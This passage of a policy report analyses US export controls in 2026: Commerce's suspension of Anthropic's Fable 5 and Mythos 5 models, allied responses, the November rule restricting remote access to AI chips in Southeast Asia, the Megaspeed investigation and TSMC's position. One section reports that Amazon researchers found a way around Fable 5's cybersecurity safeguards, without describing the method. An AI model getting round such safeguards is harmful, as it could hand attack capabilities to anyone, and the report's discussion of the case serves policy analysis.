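Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The first is a poor fit for the suspension because it was written for a few hostile states, and Lutnick used it to restrict everyone from Japanese bankers to Australian intelligence officers.

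The ban also applied inside the United States, through a concept called a deemed export. If a company in California releases controlled technology to an Indian engineer in the same office, the law can treat this as an export to India. Blocking foreign internet connections would therefore not have satisfied the order. Many businesses build Claude into their own software, so one automated connection may carry requests from employees of many nationalities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and no grace period to build one, so it switched both models off for everyone.

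It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, but a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Harvard essay notes that BIS has classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that in 2016 BIS said potential access to a technology was not enough to count as a release.

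Commerce's best reply would probably concern distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this, so the argument is awkward for it to dismiss. But the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could work backwards from it to the source code.

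The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, which is to treat individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. That would settle the question of release, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's replies.

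The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, so there was little urgency for a court to decide the case. The legal theory looks weakest for foreigners inside the United States who only use the model, and strongest for anyone who handles the weights, such as some of Anthropic's own foreign staff.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

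The dispute began when the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Administration officials told Axios that Amazon had raised the matter and that Anthropic had not responded seriously. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem. Kessler would not discuss a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the decision followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI makes such assessments.

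Serious arguments support this position. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable 5 is the same model, a broad failure of its safeguards could give those skills to anyone with an account. Waiting for complete proof could mean acting after an attack, and an ordinary rule takes months to issue. Pressure also led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to future models and to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it refuses harmless requests more often.

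Anthropic objected first to the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness, and that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the most worrying item in Amazon's report and found that all eight could do the same thing, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the ban did not keep that ability from China.

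Anthropic's second objection was that treating one narrow weakness as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

Four members of the House, two from each party, pressed the same points in a letter on 18 June. They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

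Anthropic has the stronger argument about the specific weakness. It was judging its own product, but it named the models it compared, so others can repeat the test. It also says CAISI's researchers tested both sets of safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings. The government's wider worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats all of a model's safeguards.

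Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address either concern. A hole in the safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so the logical response is to suspend the product for everyone until the company repairs it. But Commerce's export powers concern foreigners. Anthropic's decision to shut down completely gave the government something close to a general recall, but the stated reason implied to allies that their citizens were the danger.

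### Responses in India, South Korea, Japan and Australia

India asked the United States to promise continued access to AI. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, met Helberg in Washington on 24 June, around the second Pax Silica summit. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) reports that Indian officials raised the risk that sudden restrictions could disrupt AI systems already in use. Krishnan told reporters the next day that the Americans had assured India that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*).

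The promise is known only from Krishnan's description, and the 35-government statement from the same summit does not include it. Anthropic had already provided Fable 5 to Indian customers, but when Krishnan spoke they had been without it for nearly two weeks. Washington could also still withhold the next model, since the promise applies only "once it is provided", and Krishnan said the Americans were considering an internal review before release.

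The promise is also weak because Helberg, who made it, works for the State Department, and Commerce can send an "is informed" letter without State's formal agreement. The day after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he could adjust the controls if circumstances changed. India would need a commitment from Commerce or the president to have much protection.

South Korea responded cautiously. "We are currently investigating the facts and discussing possible responses," a science ministry official said on 14 June, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. The practical loss was small because Korean companies were not yet actively using the model.

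After losing access to the models, South Korea moved closer to Anthropic. The company opened an office in Seoul on 17 June, while the ban was in force, and planned to work with Korean companies including Naver and Nexon (Yoo, *Anthropic Lands in South Korea Amid Fallout from Mythos Export Controls*, 2026). The next day, the science ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic on AI safety and cybersecurity (OraCore, *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties*, 2026). The memorandum cannot stop the Commerce Department from intervening again, but it may help South Korea be considered for access again.

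Japanese ministers do not appear to have criticised the ban publicly. Katayama's thanks on 2 June remain the clearest official statement that Japan wanted to use Mythos to prepare its financial industry for attacks. Japan had less need than most countries to protest publicly because it had direct contact with the U.S. Treasury and belonged to the G7, where allies raised the ban with Lutnick within days.

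Australia's security agencies had also received a preview of Mythos about two weeks before the ban. A spokesperson for the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber defence, said it was working with American and other partners on the "implications of frontier AI models" and remained committed to its long collaboration with Washington. In early July, Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reported that Australian agencies had not regained access to Mythos.

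None of these governments publicly condemned the United States in the statements above. All of them wanted access to the model restored, and a public dispute would not have helped.

### The trusted-partner proposal

Allies' main hope was that Washington would grant access to a category of trusted foreigners. Country representatives discussed such a plan, mainly with Lutnick, at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 15 June, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. One diplomat said the trusted partners could be countries or companies.

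If Washington trusted Japan as a country, a small hospital in Osaka could use the model on the same terms as a large bank. If Washington instead approves companies one at a time, each must make its own case, and most of the beneficiaries will probably be large firms with offices in the United States.

The United States has so far selected companies and other organisations for access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) notes that Lutnick's 26 June exemption went to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic said the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 were American and ran or defended critical systems. Their foreign employees could use the model, so an Australian at an approved American company could use it when the Australian Signals Directorate could not.

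By July, two people had told CNBC that the White House would decide which companies could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) links this to Gold Eagle, the administration's new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and said all decisions rested with the companies. In June, however, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, without any public export order.

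The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies became eager to join the trusted-partner programme, but that the programme was unclear to people outside the administration. For a foreign government, such a programme is hardly better than none, because the government cannot prepare an application without knowing the criteria or plan its cyber defences around access that officials may change without explanation.

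Britain's experience shows that a close alliance with the United States does not guarantee early access to American models. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure, which stopped the institute from testing them early. After British ministers lobbied, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced on 12 October that early access would continue. Asked whether it would last, he said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

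When Britain regained early access in October 2026, no ally was known to have a guarantee of access to American frontier models. Britain had the best arrangement, but it covered only model testing by one government institute and did not give British banks or utilities a right to use the models. The Pax Silica Declaration did not guarantee access either.

### Controlling exports while promoting them

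The Commerce Department accepted applications until 30 June for the American AI Exports Program, which offers companies government help selling American AI abroad. For most of the last three weeks of the application period, the department also barred foreigners from two of the best American models. Lutnick lifted those controls the day applications closed.

Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that Washington cannot export the full American stack while refusing its most advanced models to every foreign national. The two policies conflict only in part, because the export programme does not require sellers to offer the best model. A tax office in Manila, for example, can run well on an older one. But buyers also need to believe that the older model will still be available next year, and the June order gave no criteria for judging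 that.

The affected models matter most in cybersecurity, where being a few months behind can leave a bank open to attacks it cannot anticipate. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries asked Washington to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Attackers can move from an allied bank's systems to those of its American partners, so keeping the best defensive tool from allies puts the United States at risk too.

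Lutnick saw the review as helping American leadership. In a social media post quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His view has some merit. If criminals had used an American model for a large attack on foreign hospitals, it would have hurt exports far more than the 18-day interruption did. Aviation regulators ground aircraft without destroying their makers' foreign sales, but they do so under published procedures and regardless of passengers' nationality.

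Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) blames the volatility of U.S. policy. Washington went from opposing AI regulation to a worldwide ban and back again within a month. A strict but stable rule might have done less damage, because companies and governments could have planned for it.

Allies have some leverage. The German Marshall Fund paper points out that countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply chain, and that controls on frontier AI would not work without these countries. It proposes a permanent forum in which allies could settle disputes over access before they cause friction. At the Evian summit, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for a U.S.-led coalition with binding safety standards and agreed terms of access. Governments have created neither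 the forum nor the coalition. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister whose country belongs to Pax Silica, said that trusted partners should help set the controls.

### Whether allies turned to sovereign AI

Many commentators concluded in June that the ban would drive allies to build their own AI or adopt Chinese models. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that wants to sell governments an alternative to American technology, said they would join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

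There is much more commentary on the suspension than evidence that it changed decisions, and most of that evidence is European. The German Marshall Fund cites France's domestic intelligence service, which announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis firm Palantir with a French company, and a similar change in Germany. Neither case proves much about frontier models, because Palantir sells a different product. Intelligence agencies also rarely choose a new supplier in a few days, so the French decision was probably under way before 12 June. The European Commission's July plan on cybersecurity and AI is more relevant, but one of its aims is secure access to advanced models, which is different from replacing them.

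The Indo-Pacific's best-known sovereign AI projects started before the ban. South Korea had its national model project, Sarvam had presented its Indian models in February, and Singapore had been developing SEA-LION for years. The ban may have led governments to give such projects more money or urgency, but the Indian, Korean and Australian officials who responded to it did not announce new funding or a change of supplier. Japan's and India's next fiscal years begin in April 2027, and their budgets will be a better test of the ban's effect than ministers' statements last summer.

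Use of Chinese models is also hard to attribute to the suspension. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, barely two weeks after Fable 5 came back. A developer in Jakarta who switched to Kimi that month may have done so because it was good and cheap. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called Kimi's progress "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules if those rules slowed American companies.

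Between June and November 2026, the allies appeared to seek something more modest than sovereignty. South Korea signed an agreement with Anthropic in June, and Britain lobbied for its testing rights until it regained them in October. On 15 November, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration with Washington. Krishnan himself recommended having at least three or four reliable suppliers for each important technology. That is far cheaper than building a national frontier model, and it would have kept most services running in June, since Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products remained available.

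Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University told Information Age that access to foreign models is not the same as sovereignty and that Australia should develop its own. A local model could serve Australian hospitals or schools well without being the best in the world, but it would not have replaced Mythos. For cyber defence, an agency needs a model at least as good as the attackers', and none of the four governments has one of its own.

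## Chip export rules and data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours

The June 2026 order against Anthropic was a new use of export controls, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. As the restrictions tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of those chips, importing far more than the size of their economies would suggest. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips but could apparently still rent them.

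In a typical arrangement, a cloud company installs Nvidia servers in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, and leases some or all of them to a Chinese AI lab. The lab's engineers send code and training data over a network, train the model on the chips in Johor, and transfer the finished model to China. Chinese technology companies' demand for such remote access drew billions of dollars into data centres, particularly in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story carried by CNA.

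### Rules on buyers, 2023 to May 2026

Washington first tried to control chip exports to Chinese buyers outside China through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. From then on, exporters needed a licence to ship an advanced AI chip, even to Malaysia, if it was "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The requirement also covered entities with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or 21 other countries under U.S. arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, as Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* explains.

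ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could therefore no longer equip its own data hall in Johor without a licence. But BIS did not say whether "for an entity" included a tenant. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Malaysian company could buy a thousand chips without a licence and, as most of the industry understood the law, lease all of them to ByteDance.

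The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system with three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies could import chips without limit, while China and other embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, including Malaysia and Singapore, had a default allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A government that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as much.

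TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's power:

TPP = 2 × *R* × *b*

Here *R* is the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. The default allocation would have allowed a country roughly 50,000 H100s. This approach would have limited remote access indirectly, since Chinese tenants could not have rented more chips in Malaysia than the country was allowed to have.

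The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS did warn about rented compute. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes the warning as a "red flag" for anyone supplying a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons programmes. A red flag obliges an exporter to ask questions before shipping but is not a ban, and leasing to Chinese companies continued.

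In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls on China itself by allowing case-by-case review of sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200, instead of the usual presumption of denial. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100 and less than half that of the newer B200, which is still subject to the presumption. A Chinese lab might now get a US licence to buy older chips such as the H200 for use in China, and it could rent newer ones in Malaysia without a licence.

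The drafting of the Diffusion Rule then raised doubts about even the 2023 rule. The Biden administration had moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide provision. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing that provision, some companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore still needed a licence to receive chips. Legitimate data centre operators could keep using the chips they had "until further notice". BIS did not mention renting.

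### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS finally addressed renting in its interim rule of mid-November 2026. An interim rule binds companies immediately, and the public can comment afterwards, in this case until January 2027. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule, an unusual way for an agency to describe its own work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that people within the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

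One part of the rule covers data centres worldwide, and the other covers five countries. The first part requires a licence from anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. That is equivalent to 758 H200s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

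All the Chinese customers at a site count together towards the limit. Sites that share work or balance their loads also count as one, even if only a network joins them, so a company cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A data centre could still rent 222 B300s to Chinese customers without this licence, enough to run about 27 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in its smallest set-up. The limit is much more likely to hinder the training of a large model, which needs many chips working together.

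The obligation still applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator in Johor bought its servers for Malaysian banks and later leases them to a Chinese lab, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

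Before shipping a server, a seller such as Dell must also obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide these checks, BIS will presume that the seller knew about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the problem first. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the licence requirement also applies when the data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains or supplies models for a Chinese company.

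There is one exception based on use, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products, posts or videos. A data centre could run TikTok's feed on advanced chips without a licence if it reports the arrangement to BIS. But the system must do nothing else, and a model that generates text, images or software does not qualify.

The other part of the rule now requires a licence for any advanced chip going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever its use. Recipients with a U.S. headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the parties, product, quantity and final destination of each shipment. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will judge other applications case by case, partly on how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with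 BIS. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates get a presumption of approval. The Emirates and Singapore both belong to the inner group of Pax Silica, so the difference must come from Washington's separate dealings with each.

BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or a lower standing in the American export control system. It tightened the rules for factories that make chips designed by companies in China or the five listed countries, because a Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent American chips might design its own and have them made abroad.

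### Three operators in Johor

Suppose three companies each want to install 1,000 new H200s in Johor, with a total TPP of about 15.8 million per company. They could need different permissions even if the chips were in neighbouring buildings.

| Operator | To import 1,000 H200s for Malaysian customers | To lease all 1,000 to a Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud firm | No licence, if the supplier files monthly reports | Licence needed |
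| Malaysian landlord | Licence needed, because of the destination | Licence needed for the import and for this use |
| Chinese company's subsidiary | Licence needed, because of the parent | Licence needed, because of the parent and this use |

The American firm is exempt only from the country requirement. WilmerHale points out that BIS made no exception for American operators in the data centre part of the rule. The firm can therefore expand freely as long as it serves banks in Kuala Lumpur or its own parent, but it needs permission to let a Chinese lab use its machines.

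The Malaysian landlord needs a licence to import the chips even if it has no Chinese customers, because it is a non-American company in a listed country. If a Chinese tenant uses all 1,000 chips, the landlord also needs permission for that lease. The landlord could instead provide only the building and electricity while the tenant brings its own servers. The tenant would then be in the same position as the Chinese subsidiary, but the rule would still cover the landlord, because it applies to anyone in possession of the hardware, including an operator that did not import it.

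The Chinese subsidiary has needed a licence since November 2023, even for a single chip, and registering it in Malaysia does not change that. According to A&O Shearman, BIS reviews some lower-performance chips case by case for companies headquartered in China, while more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

If the American firm leased only 700 of its 1,000 chips to the Chinese lab, the total would be about 11.1 million TPP, just under the new limit. The lease would still need a licence, because BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covers a data centre where a Chinese company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the compute. A lease of 400 chips would fall below both thresholds. A data centre with 10,000 chips could exceed the new limit by leasing only a tenth of them.

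BIS also says the 2023 rule has always meant this, so companies that leased mostly to Chinese customers may have been breaking the law for three years without knowing it. It advises them to report themselves. An operator that wants to keep a large Chinese tenant after February must ask BIS for a licence, and BIS may penalise it for having already leased to that tenant.

The rule is open to legal challenge. It reverses BIS's earlier advice on renting, and BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, so challengers could question whether BIS already had that power. The country requirement is easier to defend because it applies to physical chips crossing a border.

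### The Megaspeed investigation

Much of the political pressure for the rule came from the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. Megaspeed became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. U.S. authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China, and Singapore is also investigating the company.

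Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business complies with American export controls. It has hired a U.S. law firm to review its compliance and inventory its processors. In a joint statement in November, the Justice and Commerce departments referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which is not an accusation.

On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The six include Megaspeed's parent, its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and a Singapore company owned by Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with one of the Malaysian subsidiaries, Speedmatrix. American suppliers now need a licence to deal with any of the listed companies and will probably not get one. Commerce based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that diversion happened.

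News coverage tends to conflate two allegations. One is that servers are smuggled through Malaysia to China, and such shipments have required a licence since 2022. The other is that Megaspeed and Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. The reports named a data centre belonging to YTL Power, a Malaysian company, which calls them "completely untrue". If the chips did stay in Johor, whether anyone broke the law would depend heavily on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule.

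The case also shows how slowly Washington enforces its rules. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the next month. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months later. By then the affair had become a scandal over a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom U.S. authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the suspicion groundless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay. Commerce had not added any company to its blacklist since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

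The reach of the listing is in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, observed that it lacks the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. That could be a large gap, since TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS rejects his reading and says that nobody may now export advanced AI chips to Megaspeed without a licence, wherever the chips were made.

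### Malaysia's exposure and response

Malaysia has more to lose than its neighbours. It has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026 the government approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, over a third of all approved investment. Approvals since 2021 total about 385.7 billion ringgit, though companies may have spent only part of this money.

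The rule's most immediate damage came from suppliers halting shipments. Within about a week, Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro, which build its chips into servers, to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. Those people did not know whether the halt was temporary. BIS had not required a total stop, and American-owned buyers were exempt, so Nvidia appears to have paused while it worked out how to comply. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence "while the 90-day clock is ticking". BIS has published answers to common questions on its website, along with reporting instructions for companies that claim an exemption, which it warns may change.

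Investors and banks also reacted quickly. Shares in YTL Power, Nvidia's partner in Johor, fell 10.4% on 26 November even though Malaysia's main share index rose that day, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips*. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, and ByteDance may drop the deal.

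The effect on the whole economy looks modest by comparison. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. The economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. But the effect could exceed CIMB's worst case. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one person's opinion, and much of the capacity may never have been real, since operators sometimes reserve electricity early to fix its price and later pay a penalty for not using it.

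Malaysian ministers have chosen to cooperate. "We will comply," said Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister. He played down the danger, saying that Western companies dominate large-scale cloud computing in the country and mostly use the capacity themselves. If he is right, most existing data centres will keep operating under the American exemption, and the losses will fall on local operators and their Chinese customers. The trade ministry is in talks with Washington and has directed that data centre operators not host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies.

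The ministry's position has changed considerably since June 2025, when it said that AI servers were not controlled goods under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act and that local data centres were free to decide whom they leased to. In July 2026 it introduced requirements for exporting American AI chips or moving them through Malaysia. It now plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of processors they import, counting only those under U.S. export controls.

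Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in late November that data centre operators had not yet given his ministry details of their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose these details, and most are bound by confidentiality agreements. A company that rents out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines. The digital ministry expects to put a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, and the American deadline for operators falls in February.

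### Singapore's position

Singapore's difficulty has more to do with the chip trade than with data centres. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than the year before. That figure is a poor measure of how many chips are in Singapore, because Nvidia also records some of its sales to Taiwan and China there. But much of the region's chip business passes through Singaporean companies, and a reseller in Singapore now needs an American licence to sell a controlled server even to a local buyer.

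Singapore's government has avoided a public quarrel with the United States. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was working with the United States on chip export enforcement while the Megaspeed investigation continued, and the government noted that the reports of paused shipments were unconfirmed. The authorities have also been increasing checks on exporters' paperwork. *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, says that enforcement across the region used to be inconsistent, and that some companies assumed they had no problem until customs officers stopped a shipment. It argues that Singaporean companies that can prove where their hardware goes will win business from those that cannot.

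That is plausible for large companies with compliance departments. It would be more convincing if good records reliably led to a licence, but BIS has promised only to consider each case.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

BIS justifies the rule by arguing that rented chips can train models for cyberattacks, espionage and weapons development. The rule's success depends on how much Chinese labs need those chips. The Financial Times reports that China's leading labs still rely heavily on Nvidia's processors for their best models, especially in the early stages of training, despite Beijing's efforts to promote domestic chips.

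It is hard to establish how much of that compute is abroad, partly because Malaysia's own government does not know. Epoch AI's figures for April 2025 put 15% of world compute in China and 10% outside both China and the United States. As a rough upper limit, Chinese companies would have increased their supply by two thirds if they had rented all of that 10%. The real share was certainly much smaller, since Europeans, Japanese and others use their own data centres, but chips abroad are often better than those a lab can get in China. The figures are also out of date because of construction since then.

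The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to offshore Nvidia chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models in early December, so adding about six months between releases might leave Moonshot around nine months behind before each new model.

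In a policy paper about 2028, Anthropic argues that tighter controls can help the United States secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that outcome because cheap Chinese open-weight models compete with Claude for customers. That does not make the argument wrong, but a 12-month lead would be about four times the present gap on broad public tests and larger than even Moonshot's pessimistic forecast implies. To reach it, Washington would probably also need to stop Chinese labs from copying American models, and China's chipmakers would have to make little progress.

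Jensen Huang takes the opposite view and argues that the United States should keep selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies so that they continue to depend on American technology. Nvidia's interest in this policy is at least as obvious as Anthropic's in the reverse. The argument still has some merit, because the earlier controls pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers. Renting arguably served Huang's purpose better than selling does, because a chip in Johor is monitored by an operator that Washington can threaten, and Washington has no such leverage over an H200 in Shenzhen. Yet the January rule opened a way to sell the H200 in China, while the November rule restricts renting the same chip in Malaysia.

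The controls also have gaps. A Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States, because the November rule applies only to data centres abroad. It can also use small amounts of compute at separate sites, and it may find intermediaries who hide its ownership. These gaps are hard to use for training a large model in secret and more useful for running finished models, so the rule will probably do more to delay Chinese labs' next models than to limit the use of existing ones.

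Recent Chinese releases cannot settle the matter, since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule took effect. Existing leases may continue until 17 February 2027, or later if BIS grants licences, so the first models trained without those leases are unlikely to appear before mid-2027.

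## Taiwan's chip factories and the U.S. trade agreement

Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture the chips that BIS restricts, because it has no factory of its own for them. Taiwan is a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. AMD, Apple, Broadcom and Qualcomm also use TSMC, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026).

TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking, or foundry services, in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover every kind of chip, including cheap ones for televisions, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing.

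### What TSMC does that others cannot

A foundry prints a chip's circuits onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, in dozens of layers. One small flaw can ruin a chip, so a process makes money only if most of the chips on each wafer work. Like TSMC, Samsung and Intel have leading-edge processes and buy lithography machines from ASML, but neither has matched TSMC's output of working leading-edge chips.

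The high cost of new factories protects TSMC's lead. A factory for 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation in production, costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). TSMC expected to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Samsung's foundry business had sales of $3.26 billion in the second quarter. A year of sales at that rate would cover about half the cost of the cheapest such factory, though Samsung can also draw on its memory profits.

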